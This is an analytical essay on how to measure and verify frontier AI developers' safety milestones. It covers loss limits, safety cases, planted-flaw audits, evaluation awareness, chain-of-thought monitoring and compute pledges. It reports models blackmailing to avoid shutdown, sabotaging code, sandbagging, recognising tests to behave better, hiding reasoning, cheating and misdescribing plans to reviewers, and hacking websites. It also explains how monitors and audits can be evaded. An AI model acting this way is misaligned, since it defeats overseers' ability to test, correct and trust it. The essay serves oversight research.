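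A precursor serves the same purpose as the start level in the formula, and a short test may be enough to detect it. An outsider could also compare a developer's thresholds with the common list to see which ones are missing. But nobody knows how many months separate a precursor from the capability it precedes, and a single new model may acquire both.

Pachocki proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, on 22 November 2026. During *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a *perplexity* (e raised to the power of the loss) of about 2, so the model is on average as unsure as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects new "transformative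 capabilities" as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know what they will be.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross them "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". This has the form of an ordering condition, and Sam Altman backed it. However, Pachocki specified neither the first limit nor the milestone. Three of his colleagues quickly explained that OpenAI was not making a specific proposal (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

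A trigger needs to be predictable, and researchers can predict loss fairly well from the size of a planned training run. A developer could therefore tell before the run whether the new model was likely to cross the limit. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki.

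But Kaplan also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that on OpenAI's own curve, GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, so anyone watching only loss would have missed it. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

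Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 words. One splits them into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, for a total of 910. The other splits them into 1,600 tokens with an average loss of 0.60, for a total of 960. The second model is closer to any limit on loss per token, even though it predicted the passage less well. Dividing each total by the number of words corrects for this, and OpenAI's staff said the adjustment was not hard. But the companies would still have to agree on what text to use.

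A developer might also game the limit. Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be easier to game, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough.

### What has to come first

*The Checklist* (2024), by Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman, gives his best guess at the broad sequence of goals a company like his would have to achieve. Before AI can replace people in every job that they could do remotely, Bowman wants developers to have alignment training that largely works for such systems, safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a system tried to cause it, and security that could stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. Before AI becomes broadly superhuman, he says developers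 must have fully solved the core problems of alignment or a nearly equivalent problem, such as making systems reliably accept human correction.

Bowman describes goals and mostly leaves the tests for later, so an outsider could agree with every item in this sequence and still not know how far along a company was. But writing down the sequence lets others criticize its order. For example, if AI multiplies the output of AI researchers several times over before it becomes broadly superhuman, states will have a strong reason to steal it at that earlier point. A company that delays its strongest security until the superhuman stage would have it too late.

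The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap, which its two writers describe as a very rough draft, requires safety work to be finished before models take over the management of AI development, but not before they can automate AI research. It assumes that a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. By default, this company keeps improving its models until they can automate both AI research and technical safety work. It then stops improving them and spends most of its lead on safety, with the models doing much of the work. The company lets the models manage further AI development only once they are sufficiently aligned and competent.

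The argument for waiting this long is that more capable models can do more safety research, so a month of pause is worth more later than earlier. This assumes that the company can keep its models under control until then. The company must also finish the work before its lead runs out, and nobody can know precisely when that will be. The roadmap does not claim that the plan is safe. It describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the plan's most likely outcome, and predicts that real companies will drift past the stopping point without making a deliberate decision. To check such a plan, an outsider would need to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research and have a test for "sufficiently aligned", which the roadmap leaves largely to judgement.

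On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that "structured safety documentation" should be required before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use safety cases. But OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star", so a run could continue with documentation that falls short of one.

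Under OpenAI's guidelines, the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the announcement. A colleague who did not write the documentation then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if staff fail to acknowledge a priority alert in time. The guidelines also advise developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block a run, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or the use of finished models.

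By 18 November, OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company wrote that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Reviewers judge whether the protections at each stage are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", with no set pass mark. Under the September guidelines, auditors would get enough access to verify the safety documentation, but public disclosure would cover the findings of investigations into serious incidents, so the public would learn most about a safety case after it had failed.

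| Proposal | What must exist | Before what | How an outsider would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, *The Checklist* | Largely working alignment, strong safeguards and security; later, a full solution to alignment | AI that can do all remote work; later, broadly superhuman AI | Mostly from the developer's own arguments |
| *AI 2040* roadmap | AI aligned and competent enough to manage AI development | Handing that job to AI | Only with inside access, and no agreed test |
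| Pistillo | A safety case, and safety measures that match it | Set stages of development and deployment, with thresholds for precursory capabilities | By comparing thresholds with a common list and reading any test results the developer publishes |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Safety documentation, ideally a safety case | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | From auditors, or from incident reports afterwards |
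| Pachocki, November 2026 | A concrete advance in monitoring, not yet specified | Crossing a common limit on loss and other measures | From published loss figures, once developers agree on the limit and the advance |

OpenAI's condition is the easiest of the five to apply, because a company always knows when it is about to continue a training run. It also applies to every run, however capable the model. But it requires documentation, which a company can nearly always produce, so it restrains OpenAI only if the reviewers are willing to reject inadequate documents.

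### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic applied a condition of this kind to itself in November 2026. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the next generation would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

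This is an ordering condition, because safety progress has to come before training. Unlike most milestones, it states a consequence for falling short. But it has no published test, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has made enough progress. The paragraph announcing the delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), does not say what the higher standard is or how Anthropic will measure progress towards it. Neither the Associated Press nor *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports any test.

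Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built computing clusters with tightly limited access for its most sensitive models. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, improving its training data and checking whether new algorithms would make models harder to monitor. These are inputs, activities and outputs rather than outcomes. The 18,000 fixes show effort, but outsiders do not know how serious the flaws were or how many remain. An outcome test might require that an outside team with an ordinary employee's access fail to remove the model's weights from the new clusters within a month. Anthropic could publish such a test without revealing how the clusters work.

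Without a test, outsiders will learn little about progress from the start of training. Suppose a company that has made good progress would start in January 95% of the time, and one that has made poor progress would start 80% of the time because its competitors are not waiting. A January start would then raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of good progress from 50% to only 54%. An extension would lower that estimate to 20%, but it would also be good evidence that Anthropic takes its own condition seriously.

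Outsiders also can't easily judge whether the delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover would be egregious enough for someone inside to blow the whistle. A third pointed to the delay's other drawbacks for Anthropic, especially moving researchers away from capability work. Anthropic could answer the first commenter by publishing its original schedule, or by asking the embedded evaluators it has begun working with to confirm that schedule.

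Under the lead-time formula with a four-month doubling time, halting all capability growth for six weeks would let nine months of safety work start at roughly 43 hours instead of 34. The real gain is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and its algorithms while the pretraining run waits. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and that may be right as a measure of commercial cost.

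Amodei also announced an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The rule is more precise than the condition on pretraining, since an evaluator with access to the company's records could compare two dates, but Anthropic would still have to decide which models advance the frontier. The waiting period also ends after two weeks whatever anyone has found, so it is not an ordering condition. Anthropic could make it one by naming the tests it will run in those two weeks and the results that would prolong the wait. Amodei wants legislation that would block models above certain capability thresholds if safety has not kept up, and regulators would need the same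 kind of test.

### Naming a test before anybody has the technique

The usual objection to requiring that specific safety work be finished before a given capability level is that nobody knows today which technique a future system will need. A developer that had promised in 2020 to perfect a particular method before reaching today's capabilities might have spent years on something irrelevant. OpenAI makes a related point when it says that safety cases for AI cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

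A plan can avoid much of this difficulty by specifying the test and leaving the technique open. A building code can require a wall to hold back fire for two hours without naming the material. Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, is closer to naming the material. These monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and a successor could exist and be no good. His condition could instead read:

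> Before crossing the limit, a developer must show that its monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 sabotage attempts that an outside team has set up, while flagging no more than 1% of ordinary work.

The developer could meet this requirement by reading the model's reasoning, examining its internal workings, or using a method that doesn't exist yet. The numbers are made up and someone would have to defend them, but arguing over whether 95 is high enough is more productive than arguing over whether a technique counts as a successor.

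This reply is weaker if the test stops working. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade as models improve, and he expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated. A model that recognises a staged sabotage exercise may behave differently than it would in real work. He also wrote of future capabilities that "we may not be testing for them today". A plan can partly allow for this by stating when a result no longer counts, for instance if the model recognises more than a stated share of the tests as tests. OpenAI's blocking thresholds could serve this purpose. The plan can also let an outside body replace a test that has stopped working, as long as it does so before anyone sees the developer's results on the new test. It is a separate research question which alignment tests are valid to begin with.

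Stein-Perlman thinks that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue past a limit, even when it is safe, and that nobody is likely to find a way soon. If he is right, developers cannot honestly specify a test that would show the next model is safe, but they can still specify tests that would show they are not ready to continue. For example, a monitor that misses half of the crude sabotage attempts in an exercise will not reliably catch subtle ones in real work. Requiring a developer to pass such tests before continuing can stop a training run, but it does not guarantee safety, and the developer should say so.

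Developers may reasonably worry that outsiders would keep adding tests. Pachocki suggests a first limit followed by successive ones. As a compromise, developers could settle the list of tests for the next limit and leave later lists until they know more. They would then have to predict only which tests will still work on their next generation of models. Those predictions may be wrong, but developers can already try the tests on the current generation.

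## Measuring progress in alignment research

A developer can set a security milestone based on RAND's security levels and test it by hiring a team to try to steal the model weights. Alignment research has no comparable scale. Researchers count lies told under pressure, hidden objectives found and sabotage attempts caught, but nobody knows how to convert one count into another, or what total would show that a model is aligned.

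Alignment tests can also mislead because a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would elsewhere. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 defines misalignment as a "latent property of a specific computation". Under this definition, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. This includes computations that nobody can observe, so every available measure is a proxy. A milestone based on a proxy is reliable only to the extent that the proxy tracks misalignment.

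### Auditing models with planted flaws

The blind audit, the kind of test used in the first section's hypothetical promise, is the measure most like an exam for alignment researchers. The auditors' score is the share of planted flaws they describe correctly.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known example in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this hidden objective. The fourth could only send it prompts, while the other three also had its weights and training data.

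The successful teams searched the training data, provoked the model into revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers*, which argues for relying on audits, cites the study as evidence that several independent methods can reveal facts that ordinary behavioural testing misses. It also describes the circumstances as "relatively favorable".

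Auditors did worse in a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether they could detect models that deliberately underperform. A red team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a blue team could not reliably identify which ones. Tests that looked only at the models' behavior failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on the task restored the hidden abilities, even with a single correct demonstration, but it sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing, so using it as a detector would produce false positives.

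The two results do not show that auditing got worse between March and December 2025, because the flaws and the effort that went into hiding them were different. If a developer announces that "our auditors now find 80% of planted flaws", that is progress only if the flaws are at least as hard to find as last year's. A milestone should therefore specify who plants the flaws, what they know about the auditors' methods, and what they gain if the auditors fail. It should also include models with no planted flaws, so that auditors can't get a perfect score by reporting a flaw in every model.

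### How many flaws an audit has to catch

Four teams audited the 2025 model, but they all looked for the same planted flaw, so the study provides only one data point for estimating what share of planted flaws audits catch.

Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its audit catches at least 95% of planted flaws. If the true catch rate were only 95%, the audit would catch all of n independent flaws with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. The developer needs enough flaws to make such a lucky run unlikely, which means a probability of 5% or less:

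0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The audit must therefore catch all 59 flaws. If it misses one, the developer needs a larger sample, and must write this requirement into the rule in advance. Otherwise the developer could keep adding flaws until the audit passed.

| Misses allowed | Planted flaws needed | Chance that an audit with a true catch rate of 99% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
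| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The last column shows why a developer might prefer the larger samples. An excellent audit fails the 59-flaw version almost half the time, because an audit that misses even one flaw fails the test. By the same method, catching 16 out of 20 flaws, as in the invented promise, would show only that the audit catches at least about 60% of planted flaws.

These figures assume that the flaws are independent. If the planting team uses one recipe to make 59 variants of a model that flatters its users, an audit that finds the first will probably find the rest, and the developer will have learned about only one kind of flaw. Even if all 59 flaws are different, the results apply only to the kinds of flaws the team knows how to plant.

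Natural flaws may differ from planted ones. A planting team usually adds its flaw in a short, separate round of training, which may leave a clearer trace than a tendency the model picked up gradually over a long run. The team can plant only flaws it can think of, and it knows the right answer, whereas an auditor who suspects a natural flaw may have no way to confirm it. The natural flaws that remain in a finished model are also those the developer's earlier checks did not remove, so they are likely to be harder to find than average.

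Repeated auditing makes this last problem worse. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers audit a model, retrain it when they find signs of misalignment, and repeat until the signs disappear, but warns that each round selects somewhat for models that can pass the audits. How much this matters depends partly on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose the audit misses 5% of misaligned models and always clears aligned ones. If one training run in ten produces a misaligned model, a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being misaligned. If nine in ten do, the chance is 31%. A developer whose model fails six audits and passes the seventh should suspect that it is in the second situation, even though the audit is as accurate as before. An outsider who sees only the pass cannot make that adjustment, so developers should publish the number of attempts along with the result.

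### Bad behaviour in realistic tests

Researchers can also put an unmodified model in a simulated workplace, give it tools and a reason to misbehave, and count how often it does. This avoids the artificiality of planted flaws. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four failures of this kind in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In the same team's experiments a year earlier, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

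Such tests can show change over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests whether models will sabotage AI safety research. It found no unprompted sabotage in any model it tested. Models in earlier rounds often refused to help with safety research, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, two Anthropic models from 2026, almost never refused. The institute also gave models a transcript in which an attempt at sabotage had already begun and recorded what they did next. It wrote that these results "warrant close attention". An outsider who saw only the first test's results would have been more reassured than one who saw both.

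Sample size also limits what a count of zero can show. If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent runs, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean runs. At that rate, a model that staff use millions of times could still misbehave hundreds of times. The estimate also holds only for situations like those in the test.

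The more awkward problem is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately failing a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being evaluated. When the researchers altered that reasoning to make the model more or less aware of being tested, greater awareness led to fewer covert actions. They could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

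How large could that part be? Take the simplest case, in which a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and normally otherwise:

measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If o3 had recognised no tests before training, it would have had to recognise 97% of them afterwards for recognition alone to explain the whole fall. That seems high, so the training probably did some good. But by the same formula, a developer could report a steady decline in deception even if its models behaved no differently in real use. A real rate of 10% would be measured as 7% if the model recognised 30% of tests, and as 0.5% if it recognised 95%.

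Models have become more aware of being tested, and this awareness has become harder to detect. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview appeared even more aware of tests than Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Interpretability tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without saying so in writing. If these suspicions occurred at random, they would hide less than a third of the model's bad behaviour. If they were concentrated in the most dramatic scenarios, the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk would be the least reliable. A milestone for deceptive behaviour therefore needs to include both the rate of deception and the rate at which the model recognises tests, broken down by type of scenario.

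### Looking inside the model and reading its reasoning

The 29% figure is an interpretability finding. Developers cite such findings as evidence in their safety assessments, but a finding such as "this feature represents deception" is only a label someone has given to a pattern of activity, and it is useful if it predicts behaviour.

A fair test would give researchers access to a model's internals and have them predict, before seeing any output, which of several hundred new prompts will lead it to deceive. A second group would make predictions for the same prompts after studying only the model's past behaviour. The score would be how much more accurate the first group's predictions are, since a method that adds nothing to ordinary observation should get no credit. The 2025 audit came close to such a comparison, but the team without access to the model's internals also lacked its training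 data, so it is impossible to tell which of the two made the difference.

The method can fail because the features people find are incomplete. *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges that researchers lose information when they translate complex internals into concepts like "goal". A feature that predicts crude lies in one model may miss subtle ones in the next, so researchers have to repeat the test on each generation. Anthropic seems to have had similar doubts, since it was less confident in the interpretability parts of its now retired alignment goal than in the rest.

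The model's written chain of thought is a source of evidence that takes less work to study. To measure how informative it is, researchers can give a model a hint that they know will influence its answer and count how often its reasoning mentions the hint. They can also check how often a monitor reading the reasoning catches bad actions that a monitor reading only the actions would miss. Researchers can track both scores over time, and a fall in either would be a clear warning that the chain of thought is becoming less informative.

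A high score can become misleading if training rewards models for the content of their reasoning. A model that is penalized for writing "I will cheat" may learn to omit the sentence and cheat anyway. This has happened to some degree in practice. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that its models' reasoning had been exposed to this kind of grading pressure. The next month, *Anthropic has some alignment problems* (2026) warned of looming problems for monitoring models' reasoning after The Information reported on a new technique at OpenAI. Mythos Preview's silent recognition of tests is a further reason for caution, because anyone who relied on its written reasoning would have missed all of it.

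### Alignment research done by AI

Some developers hope that AI will do much of the alignment research, so the quality of that research is another possible measure of progress. The largest experiment so far is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers and set them to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded).

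For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then tested the model on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers could see each other's results on a shared leaderboard, but never the test questions. They could not train the model to imitate a stronger one. A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

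The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies together the share of the gap closed on each benchmark and takes a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, whereas it would score 53% with an ordinary average. This makes it difficult to score well by fixing one narrow version of the problem. When the automated researchers worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, which is a good reason for a milestone to name several benchmarks.

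With the full set, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark that the researchers had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced bad behaviour on almost every failure in Petri, an auditing tool designed to draw out misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety were given up to eight hours each and proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea did not improve their results. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers were paid $150.

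Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct contest. The people could not improve their ideas after a trial, while the automated researchers learned from roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, but because the score is a geometric mean, a method that helps on most of the benchmarks can still fail to score above zero. Luck is also likely to have raised the best of 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high.

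A monitor that read the automated researchers' reasoning caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. One called the scoring "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others disguised forbidden training data or misdescribed their plans to the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

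In a second experiment, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten failures, against 72% for the released model. The training used around 2,400 examples, which is very few for this kind of training. Sonnet 5 had optimised for this same audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiment, where nobody had used Petri to choose the method.

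These results are good evidence that AI can fix a failure once somebody has built several sound tests for it. They are much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has a test for, or that only emerge over days of work. Chen and colleagues point out that progress on such failures could lag behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A milestone for automated alignment research should therefore include some problems without a ready-made score, and pay experts to judge the answers without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. This works only while the experts can tell a good answer from a plausible bad one.

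### Measurement and judgement in Anthropic's Risk Report

No single measure can establish that a model is aligned, so a developer has to combine several into an argument. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains the most explicit public example. It concerns whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering safety research results, in a way that later leads to catastrophe.

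Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm, including planting backdoors in code and copying the model's weights to outside computers. It then divides natural misalignment along these pathways into three types: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). For each type, the risk is a product:

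risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on eight claims, most of which give reasons for rating the equation's terms as low. Anthropic rates the terms in words and does not multiply any numbers.

| Claim | Main support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of whether models can reason without writing it down or disguise their actions | Mostly measurement |
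| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour that Anthropic has seen | Observation, plus judgement about its motives and severity |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned models and alignment assessments | Mixed |
| 4. Expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the same evidence | Mostly judgement |
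| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring of the models' work | Mixed |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to do so for pervasive misalignment | Mainly Claim 1 | Judgement |
| 7. The eight pathways cover enough of the risk | An effort to think of others | Judgement |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The difficulty of doing it undetected and the lack of a motive | Judgement |

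Claim 1 is the most important. If models cannot plan or act in secret, then Anthropic's failure to see severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. If they can, that failure is weak evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail. Some measurements support the claim. Anthropic had already assessed opaque reasoning and secret keeping in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview that April. But a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in these tests. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but expects it to become less so.

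Mowshowitz is more sceptical about evaluation awareness. Anthropic argues under Claim 3 that awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. He replies that what matters is how far it undermines them when the model is dangerously misaligned, since such a model has the most to gain from behaving well in tests. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (2026), its main disagreement with the company was also about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment.

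Claim 5 partly assumes that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one. Events had already given some evidence against this. Mowshowitz notes that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, yet the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review. If its checks had had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catching each of those occasions, staff would have had about 141 warnings. The misses must have had a common cause, and more attempts do not make detection more likely when the monitoring covers the wrong place.

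Claim 7 is the hardest to support with measurements, because nobody can sample from unforeseen dangers. Mowshowitz compares the eight pathways to test questions. Ruling them out would be evidence about other dangers only if Anthropic had not prepared for those eight in particular.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded that its claims implied a very low risk from the pathways it covered, but rated the risk as "low" because of its uncertainty. The year before, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change. An outsider can see that the rating got worse, but not by how much, because neither label has a number attached. Anthropic has reason to be modest, since nobody has long-term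 statistics on how often misaligned AI causes failures. A speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that the company chose the term "risk report" because a safety case in other industries usually rests on decades of failure statistics.

### Do these measures track the real problem?

*Putting up Bumpers* argues that half a dozen imperfect tests are enough for early systems with roughly the abilities of a human expert, without claiming that any one test is reliable. To pass them all, a misaligned model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and any internal features that researchers can read, and tell real opportunities from artificial ones, while people regularly checked its work. The essay adds that developers had so far seen essentially no natural misalignment that thorough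 testing clearly could not have caught, and that most cases had understandable causes in training.

If six methods each miss 40% of misaligned models and their misses are independent, only 0.4% of such models get past all six. Sceptics doubt that the misses are independent, because a model that can recognise tests may pass the behavioural tests, the simulated workplaces and the conversations with an auditor for the same reason. If one misaligned model in ten can pass all of these this way and also keep its internals unreadable, at least 10% get through, however many more tests of the same kind the developer adds. The observation about past cases is also limited, because misalignment that testing could not catch would mostly be missing from the record.

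In *Claude Mythos*, his commentary on the documentation for Mythos Preview, Mowshowitz argues that a misaligned model would pass all of Anthropic's evaluations by using relatively simple strategies, if it could settle on them unnoticed during training. He cites the company's own test with a deliberately misaligned model as confirmation. He was nevertheless confident that Mythos was about as aligned as Anthropic believed. He objects more fundamentally that a sufficiently capable model could pass every test honestly and still lead to a bad outcome, because good behaviour in situations that people can set up and judge does not show what happens when the model is much more capable than they are.

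*Putting up Bumpers* concedes much of this. It expects its two main assumptions to start failing for systems that are substantially superhuman at reasoning. Such systems might get around the tests in ways that no human red team would think of. It answers that developers will by then have trustworthy AI researchers of about human level to help with the harder problem. A sceptic can reply that people would still have to judge the alignment research those systems produce. Chen and colleagues' results cover only research that can be judged with a benchmark.

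The two sides therefore differ mainly about how long the measures will keep working and whether anyone will notice when they stop. The essay proposes a relevant test, in which researchers who know all of a developer's checks try to build a misaligned model that passes every one and then takes a harmful action in a simulation. If they succeed, the checks are inadequate, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety, as the essay says, because the researchers will have tried only a small number of the possible misaligned models. A developer could still promise to repeat the test on each new generation of models and publish how long the researchers took to succeed. If that time fell from months to days, outsiders would have reason to stop relying on the other measures, even if all of them were still improving.

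## Compute, staff and budget shares as indicators

An *input share* is the fraction of a developer's compute (computing power), staff or budget that goes to safety work. Part of its appeal is that it is unaffected by a model's ability to recognise tests, which can make an alignment test stop working without anyone noticing. The figures also already exist, since companies log which teams use their chips and for how long, and they keep payrolls and accounts. A developer can also promise a share before anyone knows which research will work. For example, it can guarantee chips for interpretability researchers even though it cannot honestly guarantee that their work will succeed.

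An input share is better evidence of what a company is willing to give up for safety than of what it gets in return, because spending doesn't measure progress. In Chen and colleagues' study, automated researchers beat the ideas of far more expensive human researchers, so a developer that switched from people to AI might cut its safety budget while getting more research done.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

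OpenAI made the best-known promise of an input share in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The company said it would put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" towards superintelligence alignment over the next four years. In the summary at the top of the announcement, OpenAI mentioned the new team and the 20% in the same sentence and said that the compute was for "this effort". Further down, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

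OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members, in May 2024 after both its leaders had resigned. Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could apply for "flex" compute. OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests too.

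Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about timing, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Five sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned as chief executive, while one said the problem had existed from the start. But Leike supported the main claim under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

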